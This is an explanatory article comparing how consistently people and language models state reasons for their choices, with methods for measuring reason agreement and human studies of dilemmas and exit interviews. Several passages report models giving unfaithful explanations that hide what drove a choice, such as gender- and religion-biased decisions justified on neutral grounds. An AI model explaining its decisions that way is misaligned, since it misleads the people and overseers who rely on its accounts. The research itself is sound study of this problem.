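# Consistency of stated reasons in people and language models

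## Stated reasons, and three ways to test them

A stated reason is the explanation a person or a language model gives for its own choice or answer. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their explanations of their own answers are called self-explanations. The consistency of stated reasons is about whether a speaker gives the same reason for the same choice on different occasions, and whether the speaker's other choices fit that reason. Psychologists have questioned people's accounts of their own choices since at least the 1970s, but research on models' self-explanations is much newer.

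The Brains Blog's *Confabulation* describes an invented case in which a member of a hiring panel recommends one applicant, Tim, over another, Arya, and explains that Tim is more confident and has more relevant work experience. These are usually good reasons, but here they are false, because Arya is just as confident and experienced. Her ethnicity and appearance set off negative associations in the panel member's mind, which produced the preference without the panel member noticing. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of job and college admissions decisions in which gender or race biased participants' choices, and participants justified those choices by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had.

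A language model can do the panel member's job. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked each model to pick the more suitable candidate. The models discussed the candidates' qualifications at length, so their replies, like the panel member's answer, contained a choice and reasons for it.

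Confabulation is sincerely giving an ill-grounded reason, one that is not based on knowledge of what produced the choice. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, describes everyday confabulations as sincerely believed explanations that are ill-grounded and "normally inaccurate". Imperfect Cognitions' *Stranger than Fiction* (2017) explains that some definitions treat confabulations as false beliefs and others as ill-grounded beliefs. An ill-grounded reason may still be true by luck. A panel member with no idea why she preferred Tim might say "experience" because that is the usual answer, and experience might in fact have decided the matter. Sincerity does not show whether a stated reason is grounded, true by luck or false. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, points out that people who confabulate are unaware of the information that would make their explanations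 accurate, so they typically cannot admit ignorance or give a better explanation.

It is less clear whether the concept fits models. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests that models may show a structural analogue of confabulation, producing plausible explanations without access to the causes they describe. An early experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), recounted in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), shows what this can look like. The experimenters wrote prompts containing multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. Models followed the pattern but generally gave other justifications when asked to explain their answers. Because the experimenters had planted the cause, they knew what the explanations left out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares findings of this kind with Nisbett and Wilson's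 work on people, but cautions against treating models as human-like. That caution applies especially to the word "sincere", because it is much harder to establish that a model believes its stated reason than to show by experiment that the reason lacks grounds.

### How a model produces its reply

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

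$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favor high-scoring tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

Suppose a model is about to name a candidate, only "Tim" and "Arya" are plausible, and Tim's score is higher by one. At temperature 1, the model names Tim about 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at temperature 0.5, falls to 62% at temperature 2, and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Ten runs on the same prompt at temperature 1 would therefore name Arya two or three times on average, even though the candidates and the model are the same each time.

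The draw also affects the explanation. Once "Arya" is in the text, the model computes every later probability with that name in view, so its explanation will probably support choosing Arya. If the draw had produced "Tim", the explanation would probably have supported choosing Tim. It therefore matters whether the answer or the explanation comes first. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, distinguish post-hoc explanations, which a model writes after its answer, from chain-of-thought explanations, which it writes before. They expected the chain of thought to reveal more about how the model reached its decision, but with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models of that time, it did not do substantially better. Writing the reasons first does not remove chance either, because the model draws the tokens of its reasoning in the same way, and an early remark about Tim's education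 can influence everything after it.

A model's context window holds the text the model can use when it computes these scores. In the hiring case, this text includes the instructions, both CVs and every earlier turn of the conversation. If a user asks "Why?" after the model has answered, the context window also includes that answer and any reason the model has already given. A new conversation starts without them. Ordinary use does not change the model's parameters, so a new run on the same prompt starts from the same state as the last one, with no record of the previous output. Rozado cleared the context window between requests to keep earlier answers out of later runs. Some chat products copy notes from earlier conversations into new ones, so a proper test has to switch this feature off.

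An experimenter can't do the same with a person. A panel member who hears the question again next week may have met Tim in the meantime and changed her mind. She may also remember her earlier answer and repeat it, perhaps to avoid looking inconsistent. Her two answers could therefore agree from memory alone, which can't happen with two fresh samples from a model. A continued conversation with a model is closer to the human situation, because the model can copy the reason it gave earlier.

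### Asking again, rewording the question, changing the case

Asking again shows how much a reason depends on the occasion. Re-asking means putting the same question to the same person at a later time, and resampling means running the same prompt on a model in a fresh conversation. If a model cites experience in nineteen fresh conversations out of twenty, experience is not in the explanation because of an unlikely draw. A model that picks Tim in one run and Arya in the next will often give different reasons because it is explaining a different choice, so it is more informative to compare explanations of the same choice.

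Repetition doesn't test what caused the choice. The panel member will still have the same associations with Arya's appearance next week, and the same habit of describing candidates in terms of confidence and experience, so she may repeat a false reason. Reasons can also change from one occasion to the next and be true each time. Suppose Tim really does have more experience than Arya and also speaks a language the job requires, and both facts moved the panel member. She may mention his experience on Monday and the language on Thursday, and be right on both days. Similarly, a model's reasoning can depend on education in one run and on experience in another, and the model can explain each run correctly.

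A paraphrase test asks the same question in different words or in a different order. It can reveal that a reply depends on irrelevant features of the question, which repeating the question in identical words would never expose. In Rozado's experiment, order had a large effect. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models showed a statistically significant lean toward the first. Labels had a smaller effect. When "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" replaced the names, the models chose A 52.3% of the time. Both figures measure only the stability of answers, because Rozado counted which candidate each reply picked. A model could switch candidates when the order of the CVs changed and still give the same type of reason each time, such as the experience of whichever candidate came first.

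Rewording a question cannot detect an influence that is present in every version. If Arya's name appears in all of them, any prejudice it triggers will affect every answer, and the stated reason that hides the prejudice may also stay the same.

To find such an influence, a tester has to change the case. A counterfactual input differs from the original in one or a few stated features, and the test is whether the speaker's choice changes as the stated reason implies. Chen and colleagues give a simple example. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the observer about how the model answers such questions, even if it sounded reasonable. Rozado also made this kind of change, presenting each pair of CVs twice with the names exchanged, so that an evenhanded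 chooser would have picked men and women equally often. The models picked the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time.

With people, changing the case exposes a pattern that Norton and colleagues studied. Bias Interrupters' *Identifying Bias in Hiring Guide* (2022) describes it for a choice between a man and women who differ in experience and education. When the man had more experience and less education, people tended to choose him and cited his experience. When he had more education and less experience, they again chose him but cited his education. Either explanation would be acceptable alone, and it takes both cases to show that neither qualification decided the choice.

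*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable example in GPT-5.2. The model faced a traffic dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to stay on course and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the four men died in both versions. This is weak evidence, because the researchers took only one output for each case and a random draw can reverse a close decision. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger.

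A larger experiment can separate a real influence from random variation. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 decide on 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differed in what they said about the applicant's religion. Random variation should reverse decisions about equally often in each direction, but the reversals favored applicants from minority religions. Their approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher, a net difference of roughly 90 applications. Only 12.4% of the replies in which the decision flipped cited religion. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. Karvonen and Marks (2025) reported the same problem in hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic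 Settings via Interpretability*. Once they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% with the candidate's race or gender, while the models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications.

Changing the case tests only the features that somebody thought to vary, and it doesn't show how the speaker arrived at a correct reason. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which models had to say whether an edit to their prompt would change their answer. A model could get this right by consulting its own internal states, by picking up hints in the prompt, or by knowing what language models usually do, and the test cannot distinguish between these. The last possibility is a serious one because Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models' predictions of how often they would behave in certain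 ways were no more accurate than the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general". That study tested predictions of behavior rather than reasons for a choice, but general knowledge could also produce a correct reason. For example, a panel member who knows that most panels favor experience might correctly cite experience without having noticed anything about her own decision.

### Why consistency might matter for agency

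Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognize reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. *Against Coercion* (2026) uses a weak form of it, taken from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which requires only that in at least one alternative scenario the agent would recognize a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it.

Both sentences concern what an agent would do in other circumstances, and a single choice reveals little about that, so stable, predictive reasons look like relevant evidence. If a panel member cites experience whenever asked, and switches to Arya once Arya's CV shows five more years of it, she appears to have recognized a reason and acted on it. An observer can also use her stated reason to decide which other scenarios to examine. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) applies a similar standard to language models, treating the ability to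 adjust behavior in light of new information or reasons as a critical part of moral responsibility. *Against Coercion* holds that current models arguably show some reasons-responsiveness already.

However, responding to reasons is only loosely linked to reporting them. Someone may respond reliably to experience yet believe, and tell everyone, that confidence is what counts. Keshet (2026) raises a more basic objection about models in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that learned, probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully describe how a language model works, that reasons do not guide those outputs, and that variation from random sampling is not choice. A model whose reasons passed the tests of repetition, rewording and changed cases would still be a mapping of this kind, so on Keshet's view passing them would not make it an agent.

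## How to tell whether two explanations give the same reason

Rozado only had to count the names of the chosen candidates, but reasons are harder to count. One reply might praise a candidate's "track record" and another her "years in similar roles", and someone has to decide whether these are one reason or two.

To measure agreement, a researcher collects several explanations of the same choice, decides what counts as one reason, compares the explanations in pairs, corrects for matches expected by chance, and summarizes the result in a number. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gives a large-scale example of the early steps. The researchers asked several language models to explain their answers to psychological questionnaires and obtained 1,976 explanations. They deleted stock phrases, such as remarks about the limitations of language models, because these can make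 unrelated texts look alike. Software then grouped the texts by similarity, and an expert with a background in psychology read each group to find the common pattern.

### Sorting explanations into categories

The most direct way to decide what counts as one reason is to have people sort the explanations. Researchers write a codebook, which is a list of categories with rules for using them, and two or more coders apply it independently. A human coder can see that "it fit my budget" and "the other one cost too much" both cite price. But coders also disagree with each other, and their disagreements can make a consistent speaker look inconsistent. Researchers therefore check the coders against each other, often with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

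$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

In *Measuring agreement among several raters*, Moons and Vandervieren (2025) explain that $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts. If two coders put 90% of the explanations in the same category, and chance alone would produce 38%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 0.84. *Beyond kappa* calculates $P_e$ by multiplying the two coders' rates of using each category and adding up the products.

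A high kappa shows that coders apply the codebook in the same way, but the codebook may still group different reasons together or split one reason in two.

Counting words takes less work than coding explanations, but it misses more. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers told six models the right answer to an authorship puzzle and examined how the models then explained their judgments. The word stem "stereotyp-" appeared in 68 of 114 explanations from DeepSeek V4. The researchers acknowledge that this count alone can't separate self-blame from other uses of the word.

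Another option is to have the speaker choose reasons from a fixed list. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models recommend a financial advisor for a client, or rate how risky a prompt was, and name the three factors that most influenced the output. When the models used their own words, an average of 93% of the three positions changed on a second query about the same client, and 86% changed for the risk ratings. When the models had to pick from a fixed list of factor names, both figures fell to about 24%. Much of the apparent change in reasons was probably only a change of wording. However, the fixed list also left the models with fewer factors to name, and such a list hides any reason that is missing from it.

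### From ten explanations to one score

Reason agreement is the chance that two explanations of the same choice, drawn at random, give the same reason. For example, a shopper might explain one choice ten times, citing price six times, quality three times and color once. Ten explanations form 45 pairs. The six that cite price form 15 matching pairs, the three that cite quality form 3, and the one that cites color forms none, so reason agreement is 18/45, or 0.40. The calculation is the same for a language model.

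Entropy summarizes the same data by how widely the reasons spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of explanations that give reason $i$. Entropy is zero if every explanation gives the same reason. It is about 1.30 bits for three reasons with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and about 1.58 bits if the three are equally common.

Neither number accounts for the possibility that the shopper talks about price whatever the question. To correct for this, we can pool the shopper's explanations across all questions. Suppose 50% of them cite price, 30% quality and 20% color. Two explanations drawn at random from this pool match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so the formula for kappa gives (0.40 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 0.03. This is Fleiss' kappa, which Moons and Vandervieren describe for any fixed number of raters. Here, each explanation is treated as a rater and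 each question as an item to be rated.

A score of 0.03 means that two explanations of this choice match hardly more often than two explanations taken from anywhere in the pool. It doesn't mean that the shopper picks reasons at random or that the reasons are false. A score based on one question also depends heavily on each explanation. If one of the six mentions of price had been a mention of quality, agreement would have been 16/45 and the corrected score about −0.04. Fleiss' kappa therefore averages the observed agreement over many questions.

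The codebook matters even more. A researcher could reasonably decide that price and quality are both aspects of "value for money" and merge them, with large effects on every number:

| | Three separate reasons | Price and quality merged |
|---|---|---|
| Reason agreement | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Entropy | 1.30 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Chance agreement | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Chance-corrected score | 0.03 | 0.38 |

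*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, depends on the number of categories and on how common each one is, so values from different studies can't be reliably compared.

Kappa can also be low when agreement is nearly perfect. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four language models repeatedly judge whether machine-written personnel documents followed their instructions. On one check, whether a headline began with an active verb, repeated verdicts agreed 99.80% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.523. When nearly every verdict is the same, chance agreement is also close to 100%, and a few exceptions can lower kappa sharply. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* cites critics who attribute the problem to an unrealistic assumption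 that raters always guess. Shergadwala preferred Gwet's AC1, which assumes that chance agreement arises only when raters are uncertain. AC1 for the same check was 0.996.

Those figures describe verdicts, but for reasons, a low kappa can be informative. Someone who gives "price" as the reason for every purchase is perfectly consistent, but a listener learns nothing from that about why this purchase differed from the others. In that extreme case, observed and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Reporting raw agreement alongside kappa is safest.

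### Similar sentences, different reasons

Coding thousands of explanations by hand is slow, so researchers often compare text embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, arranged so that texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

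Cosine similarity compares the lists of numbers that represent two sentences, and equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. But it reflects the whole sentence, including its topic and phrasing, while the reason may depend on a single word. "I chose this laptop because it was the cheapest" and "I chose this laptop because it was the lightest" cite different causes, though only the last word differs. "Money was tight that month" cites the same cause as the first sentence in almost entirely different words. A similarity threshold low enough to match the two sentences about money may also match the sentences about price and weight.

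Shergadwala ran into this problem because judges often justified a verdict by stating a word count, and "155" and "156" have very similar embeddings. To keep such numbers apart, Shergadwala grouped justifications only if their similarity was at least about 0.95, then measured stability as the share of runs in the largest group. Verdicts agreed in more than 99% of runs, but the stability of justifications averaged 19% when the judges checked a 200-word limit and 35% when they checked whether a career statement felt action-oriented.

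The 19% figure for the word limit depends on treating every number as a separate reason. A judge that counts 185 words in one run and 192 in the next has cited unreliable evidence, but it gives the same reason for passing the document both times, that the text is under the limit. A coder with a category for "under the limit" would probably report far more agreement. The share in the largest group also depends on the number of runs. For the word limit it was 33% with five runs and 19% with ninety, partly because the largest group in five runs always contains at least one run, or 20%. Pairwise agreement does not change systematically with the number of runs.

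Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that even close paraphrases can receive different scores. They studied automatic interpretability, in which one language model briefly describes a feature (a pattern of activity inside another model) and a scoring model tests how well the description fits new text. These descriptions raise the same question about wording and content as self-explanations do. The researchers had a model paraphrase each description three times and scored all four versions on the same passages. The average cosine similarity between versions was 0.942 for one model's features and 0.949 for another's.

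In one of the tests, called fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that fit the description. The intraclass correlation of the fuzzing scores across the paraphrases was only 0.24 for the first model and 0.27 for the second. This statistic is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, so a value of 1 would mean that rewording did not change the scores. The same kind of ratio can separate differences within people from differences between them.

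The problem was mostly limited to fuzzing. In two other tests, where the scorer predicted how strongly a feature would respond to a text or picked out the texts that activate it, the correlations were between 0.82 and 0.93. Average fuzzing scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing, so there may have been few real differences between features for the statistic to detect. Five nearly identical descriptions of a feature for algebraic equations received scores from −0.18 to 0.73 on the prediction test, but the researchers had drawn new example texts each time, and they attribute the spread to the texts used for scoring.

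A cosine similarity of 0.94 is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. For another feature, van der Ben and colleagues obtained descriptions that ranged from titles and headings to the passive voice to assembly language. They saw no obvious common concept, yet the average similarity was 0.81.

### Mutual entailment and semantic entropy

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed a stricter test for grouping a model's answers to factual questions. Two answers belong together only if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A small model trained to recognize entailment reads the question with both answers and checks each direction. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" pass. The researchers labeled 300 answers by hand and found that the small model was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions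 and 95.5% on another.

They then added up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computed the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $c$ is a group of answers with one meaning. Suppose a model produces "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Entropy over the three strings is 0.94, and it falls to 0.33 once the first two form one group. Kuhn and colleagues use natural logarithms, so in bits these values are about 1.36 and 0.47. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also give a version that needs no access to the model's probabilities and simply uses the share of samples in each group. The 1.30 bits for the shopper is a semantic entropy of this kind. (They use "confabulations"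 for answers that are wrong and vary arbitrarily between runs, which is a different sense from giving an ungrounded reason.)

Mutual entailment should keep "cheapest" and "lightest" apart however similar the sentences are, but it splits answers too finely. Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service was launched, and their method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, although the difference probably didn't matter. The same error can occur with reasons, because "it was forty dollars cheaper" entails "it was cheaper" but not the reverse. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two correct accounts of heating ice that failed the test because they presented the information in a different order. It averages the cosine similarities between embeddings instead. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the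 entropy but forms the groups from embeddings, so it again risks grouping similar sentences with different content.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared both approaches with groupings made by a human, and neither scored higher on every measure. Scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. All of these checks used answers to questions, so it is unclear how well either approach sorts stated reasons.

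Entropy also stays the same when the reasons swap frequencies. If the shopper cites color six times next month, quality three times and price once, the entropy is still 1.30 bits, even though the main reason has changed. To detect that change, a researcher has to record which reason each explanation gives and compare the explanations across the two occasions.

### Speakers with more than one reason

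Entropy can also be high because a question has several good answers. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, give the example of asking a model to name one way to measure the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding. There are several valid methods, so a well-informed model may name a different one each time.

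The same goes for the panel member who truthfully cited Tim's experience one day and his language skills another. The measures penalize such speakers heavily. If a shopper bought something for its price, quality and color, and mentions one of the three at random when asked, her reason agreement is 1/3 and her entropy is 1.58 bits. She looks less consistent than the shopper in the worked example, who could also have three stable reasons but mention the weightier ones more often.

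Farquhar and colleagues faced a version of this problem with biographies written by GPT-4. When the model regenerated a sentence, it might describe the person's family one time and profession the next. The researchers broke each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared several answers to the same question. An interviewer could likewise ask about price, quality and color one at a time, though a direct question such as "Did color matter?" may suggest a reason the shopper would not have mentioned.

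A simpler remedy is to ask for more reasons at once. Moons and Vandervieren describe a measure called proportional overlap, which divides the number of categories two lists share by the number that appear in either list. If the shopper names one of her three reasons at random each time, the average overlap is 0.33. It rises to 0.56 if she names two and to 1 if she names all three, even though only the question has changed.

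If everybody names every category, the lists always overlap completely, so overlap can't show whether two explanations give the same reason. Asking for a ranking helps because the order can still differ. If the shopper ranks price, quality, color on one day and price, color, quality on another, the rank correlation between her lists is 0.5, which reflects both the stable first place and the swap below it. Moons and Vandervieren also describe a way to compare incomplete rankings by giving each omitted category the average of the remaining ranks.

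Even a full ranking may put the reasons in the wrong order. Pawar and colleagues measured each factor's influence by changing the factor and recording how often the model's output changed. In 57.6% of the advisor recommendations, a factor outside the model's top three had more influence than one inside it. In a small follow-up, they had GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, rank every factor in 40 cases of each task. In 55.0% of the advisor cases, a factor ranked fourth or lower still had more influence than one of the first three.

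## Asking the same person again

The simplest way to test a person's consistency is to wait and repeat the question. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) did this with sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save several people by causing another person's death. In one of their six stories, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a visitor can push a switch to send it into a room with one worker instead. Participants rated whether the visitor should push the switch on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "neither". They rated the same stories again six to eight days later, and once more after another six to eight days.

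The researchers recruited 461 people online, nearly all of them British. Some did not return and others failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, which left 288 people in the first two waves and 241 in all three. Participants did not have to explain their ratings, so the study measured how stable their answers were, not how stable their reasons were.

The correlation between first-wave and second-wave ratings averaged 0.66 across the six stories. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second perfectly, and 0 that they didn't help predict them. Psychologists often accept 0.70 or more for a questionnaire, although that is only a convention. A correlation also depends on how much people differ from each other, so it doesn't show how many of them changed their answers.

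Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore counted how many participants changed their ratings. For the average story, 49% gave a different rating the second time. About half of these changes were only a matter of degree, but 14% of participants crossed the midpoint ("neither"), going from opposing an act to favoring it or the reverse. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The reversals averaged 3.56 points on a scale whose ends are six points apart, so they were not small slips around the midpoint. The gas leak story produced the most reversals, at 20%. The fewest, 8%, came from a story in which a surgeon could kill a healthy patient to provide organs for five others.

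The reversals were spread across many people rather than coming mostly from a few. Of the 288 participants, 46% never reversed a judgment, 33% did so on one story and 21% on more than one. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on a given story, chance would have left about 41% with no reversals, close to the observed 46%.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that people are less stable about sacrificial dilemmas than about other moral questions, even though these dilemmas set moral concerns against each other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected published correlations for other moral questionnaires and interviews, which range from 0.44 to 0.82. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared dilemmas directly with the general moral statements in two questionnaires and found similar stability. In an earlier study of dilemmas, Helzer and colleagues (2017)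 also found a correlation of 0.66, but they compared each person's average over five dilemmas, and averaging should smooth out some of the changes in single answers.

### Did they change their minds for a reason?

A reversal may be a good thing if the person has thought of a better argument. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this in the third wave, reasoning that someone who changes a judgment because of an argument will usually stick to the new one. Instead, people who had changed a rating between the first two waves had about three times the odds of changing it again, and for reversals the odds were about five times as high. The test counted any second change, so it does not separate people who went back to their original view from people who were still making up their minds.

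The researchers also expected that if people changed their ratings for reasons, reflective people would change theirs more often. Participants filled in short questionnaires about open-mindedness and how much they enjoy thinking, and solved problems in which the obvious answer is wrong. None of the three scores predicted who changed a rating. Two predicted reversals, but weakly and in opposite directions, and the questionnaire on enjoyment of thinking was unreliable in this sample.

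Finally, the researchers asked participants directly whether they had changed their mind about any of the stories after thinking about it or discussing it with someone. About 16% said they had, for at least one story. These people made 16.7% of the rating changes between the first two waves and 18.8% of the reversals, so they changed their answers about as often as everyone else. Some of them had not changed any answers. The researchers did not ask which story they had in mind, so they could not match a reported change of mind to a particular rating. Even so, these reports were a poor guide to whether people's answers had changed.

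### Reasons for leaving a job

Many employers interview departing staff about why they are leaving, and researchers have later asked some of the same people again. Because these people had already left, a different answer is a different reason for the same decision, so these studies give direct evidence about stated reasons.

In an early study by Lefkowitz and Katz (1969), 59% of people who had left a women's clothing manufacturer gave different answers in the exit interview and in a follow-up, as Knouse (2001) recounts in *A Diversity Exit Interview/Survey for the Military*. König, Richter and Isak report in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees’ complaints* that the leavers had held back opinions in the exit interview and adjusted their reasons to be more socially acceptable. The paper also lists several later studies that found the same kind of distortion, including work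 by Feinberg and Jeppeson (2000) on exit interviews in retailing.

People who had left because of a pregnancy or a spouse's job gave the most accurate answers in the clothing study. They had no criticism of the company to hide, which suggests that the other leavers changed their answers because they had become more willing to talk. But a pregnancy is also a single, memorable cause, so these people may have had fewer reasons to choose from.

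Zarandona and Camuso (1985) telephoned former employees 18 months after their exit interviews and again found significant changes. According to Knouse, they concluded that the exit interviews must have been the distorted version, since former employees had no reason not to be candid. That conclusion is too strong, because a person with nothing to hide can still misremember, and 18 months in a better or worse job could change how she sees the old one.

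Another study, by Hinrichs in the 1970s, compared three ways of asking professionals why they had resigned. Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon (1988), in *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews*, describe them as exit interviews by company management, exit interviews by an outside consultant, and questionnaires that the personnel department mailed out later. Over three successive years, the distribution of reasons in the management interviews did not correlate significantly with the distribution in the questionnaires. This is good evidence that an employer hears different reasons depending on how it asks. But because this comparison uses totals, it doesn't show how many people changed their reasons. Totals can match even when many individuals have swapped reasons, or differ because different people replied.

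Campion (1991), in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, sent a questionnaire to people who had left a university during 1987, 3 to 15 months after they left. For 278 of them, he could compare three accounts of the same departure: the official form, on which the supervisor had to tick a single reason; a new questionnaire to the supervisor; and the leaver's own questionnaire. Both questionnaires allowed several reasons. The table shows some of the reasons, each as a percentage of all the reasons in that source.

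| Reason for leaving | Official form | Supervisor's questionnaire | Leaver's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher wages or career opportunity | 30.7 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| Personal factors | 11.3 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Lack of promotion | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Dissatisfied with working conditions | 0.4 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Dissatisfied with supervision | 0.4 | 0.3 | 9.5 |

Leavers gave 1.67 reasons on average, so these are shares of reasons, not of people. Higher wages made up a smaller share of the leavers' own reasons than of the official ones, but more leavers mentioned wages, roughly 110 compared with 85 on the official forms. The difference is much larger for supervision, which about 44 leavers mentioned but which appears on only one official form. Supervisors filled in the forms and had to write an explanation if they ticked the supervision box.

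The official reason matched at least one of the leaver's own in 71.2% of cases, but the two accounts matched completely in only 36.9%. The official form had room for only one reason, so it could not fully match the answer of a leaver who gave more than one. But supervisors could give several reasons in their questionnaire, and they still agreed with the leaver on all of them in only 46.6% of cases, though they shared at least one in 97.5%. Some of the mismatch may come from sorting the answers into categories, because Campion's two coders initially assigned the same full set of codes to only about 70% of the leavers' answers. His study also compares different people's accounts, so it is weaker evidence that people change their own reasons than the follow-up of the clothing workers.

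Departing employees have described why they hold back. For *Exit Interviews*, Johns talked to ten editorial employees who were leaving a Sydney publishing company. All ten were careful not to damage their relationships there. One hoped for a reference from his manager, another thought she might want to come back, and all of them worried about the effect on colleagues who were staying. Johns worked in the company's human resources department, which may have made them cautious with her too. Even so, seven thought the exit interview was an effective way to voice complaints.

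Giacalone and colleagues found a similar reluctance when they asked 99 employees how fully they would express their feelings about various topics in an exit interview. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers averaged 4.56 on the topic of their immediate supervisor if they felt positive about that person and 3.22 if they felt negative. The gap was much smaller for other employees, at 3.94 and 3.67. The employees were describing what they would say rather than giving actual interviews, but their answers suggest that people with the most useful complaints are often the least willing to make them.

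A person's stated reason can change with the audience without being a confabulation. The man who wanted a reference may have known exactly why he was leaving and decided not to say. His two answers would then differ because one was insincere.

### Patients who explained their own changes

Most of these researchers had to guess why an answer had changed, but in *Reliability and validity of the Patient Benefit Assessment Scale*, van der Kluit, Dijkstra and de Rooij (2021) asked the patients, who were aged 70 or over and in a Dutch teaching hospital. An interviewer went through 21 possible goals for the hospital stay, such as less pain or being able to garden again, and patients said which ones were goals for them and how important each was. Fifty-three patients went through the list again one to three days later, usually the next day.

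A patient's goal for a hospital stay expresses what they want from it, which is much closer to a reason for a choice than a rating of somebody else's dilemma is. It is still not quite a reason, particularly since more than half of the patients in the wider study were acute admissions.

The median patient selected four of the 21 goals on only one occasion. That is 19% of the list, but the median patient in the wider study selected only five goals. Someone who picks five goals each time but replaces two of them changes four goals and keeps three of the seven picked in total, an overlap of 43%. The average weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for similar ratings of importance, was 0.38.

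Patients who had the same interviewer both times changed a median of three goals, while those who had a new interviewer changed a median of five. Van der Kluit and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that interviewers gave different instructions, because the questionnaire did not spell out every question. If so, some patients changed their answers because they heard a slightly different question, so this effect should be grouped with the effects of question wording and order.

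The researchers then asked seven of the patients to explain the differences. Some had read the question differently the second time. A patient who had trouble walking because of shortness of breath might think only of his legs on the first day and say that walking was not a problem, then take his breathing into account on the second. Others had weighed the same fact differently. For example, a patient whose partner normally did the shopping might decide that it would be nice to help after all. Others had really changed their minds because they had received new information or were recovering more slowly than they had hoped. In some cases the patient couldn't explain the difference.

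These explanations show that answers can change for ordinary reasons, even within a day or two. They come from only seven people, though, and van der Kluit and colleagues do not say how common each one was. The explanations are also stated reasons themselves, so patients could confabulate them as easily as any others. In the dilemma study, people's reports of changing their minds had little relation to how much their answers had changed.

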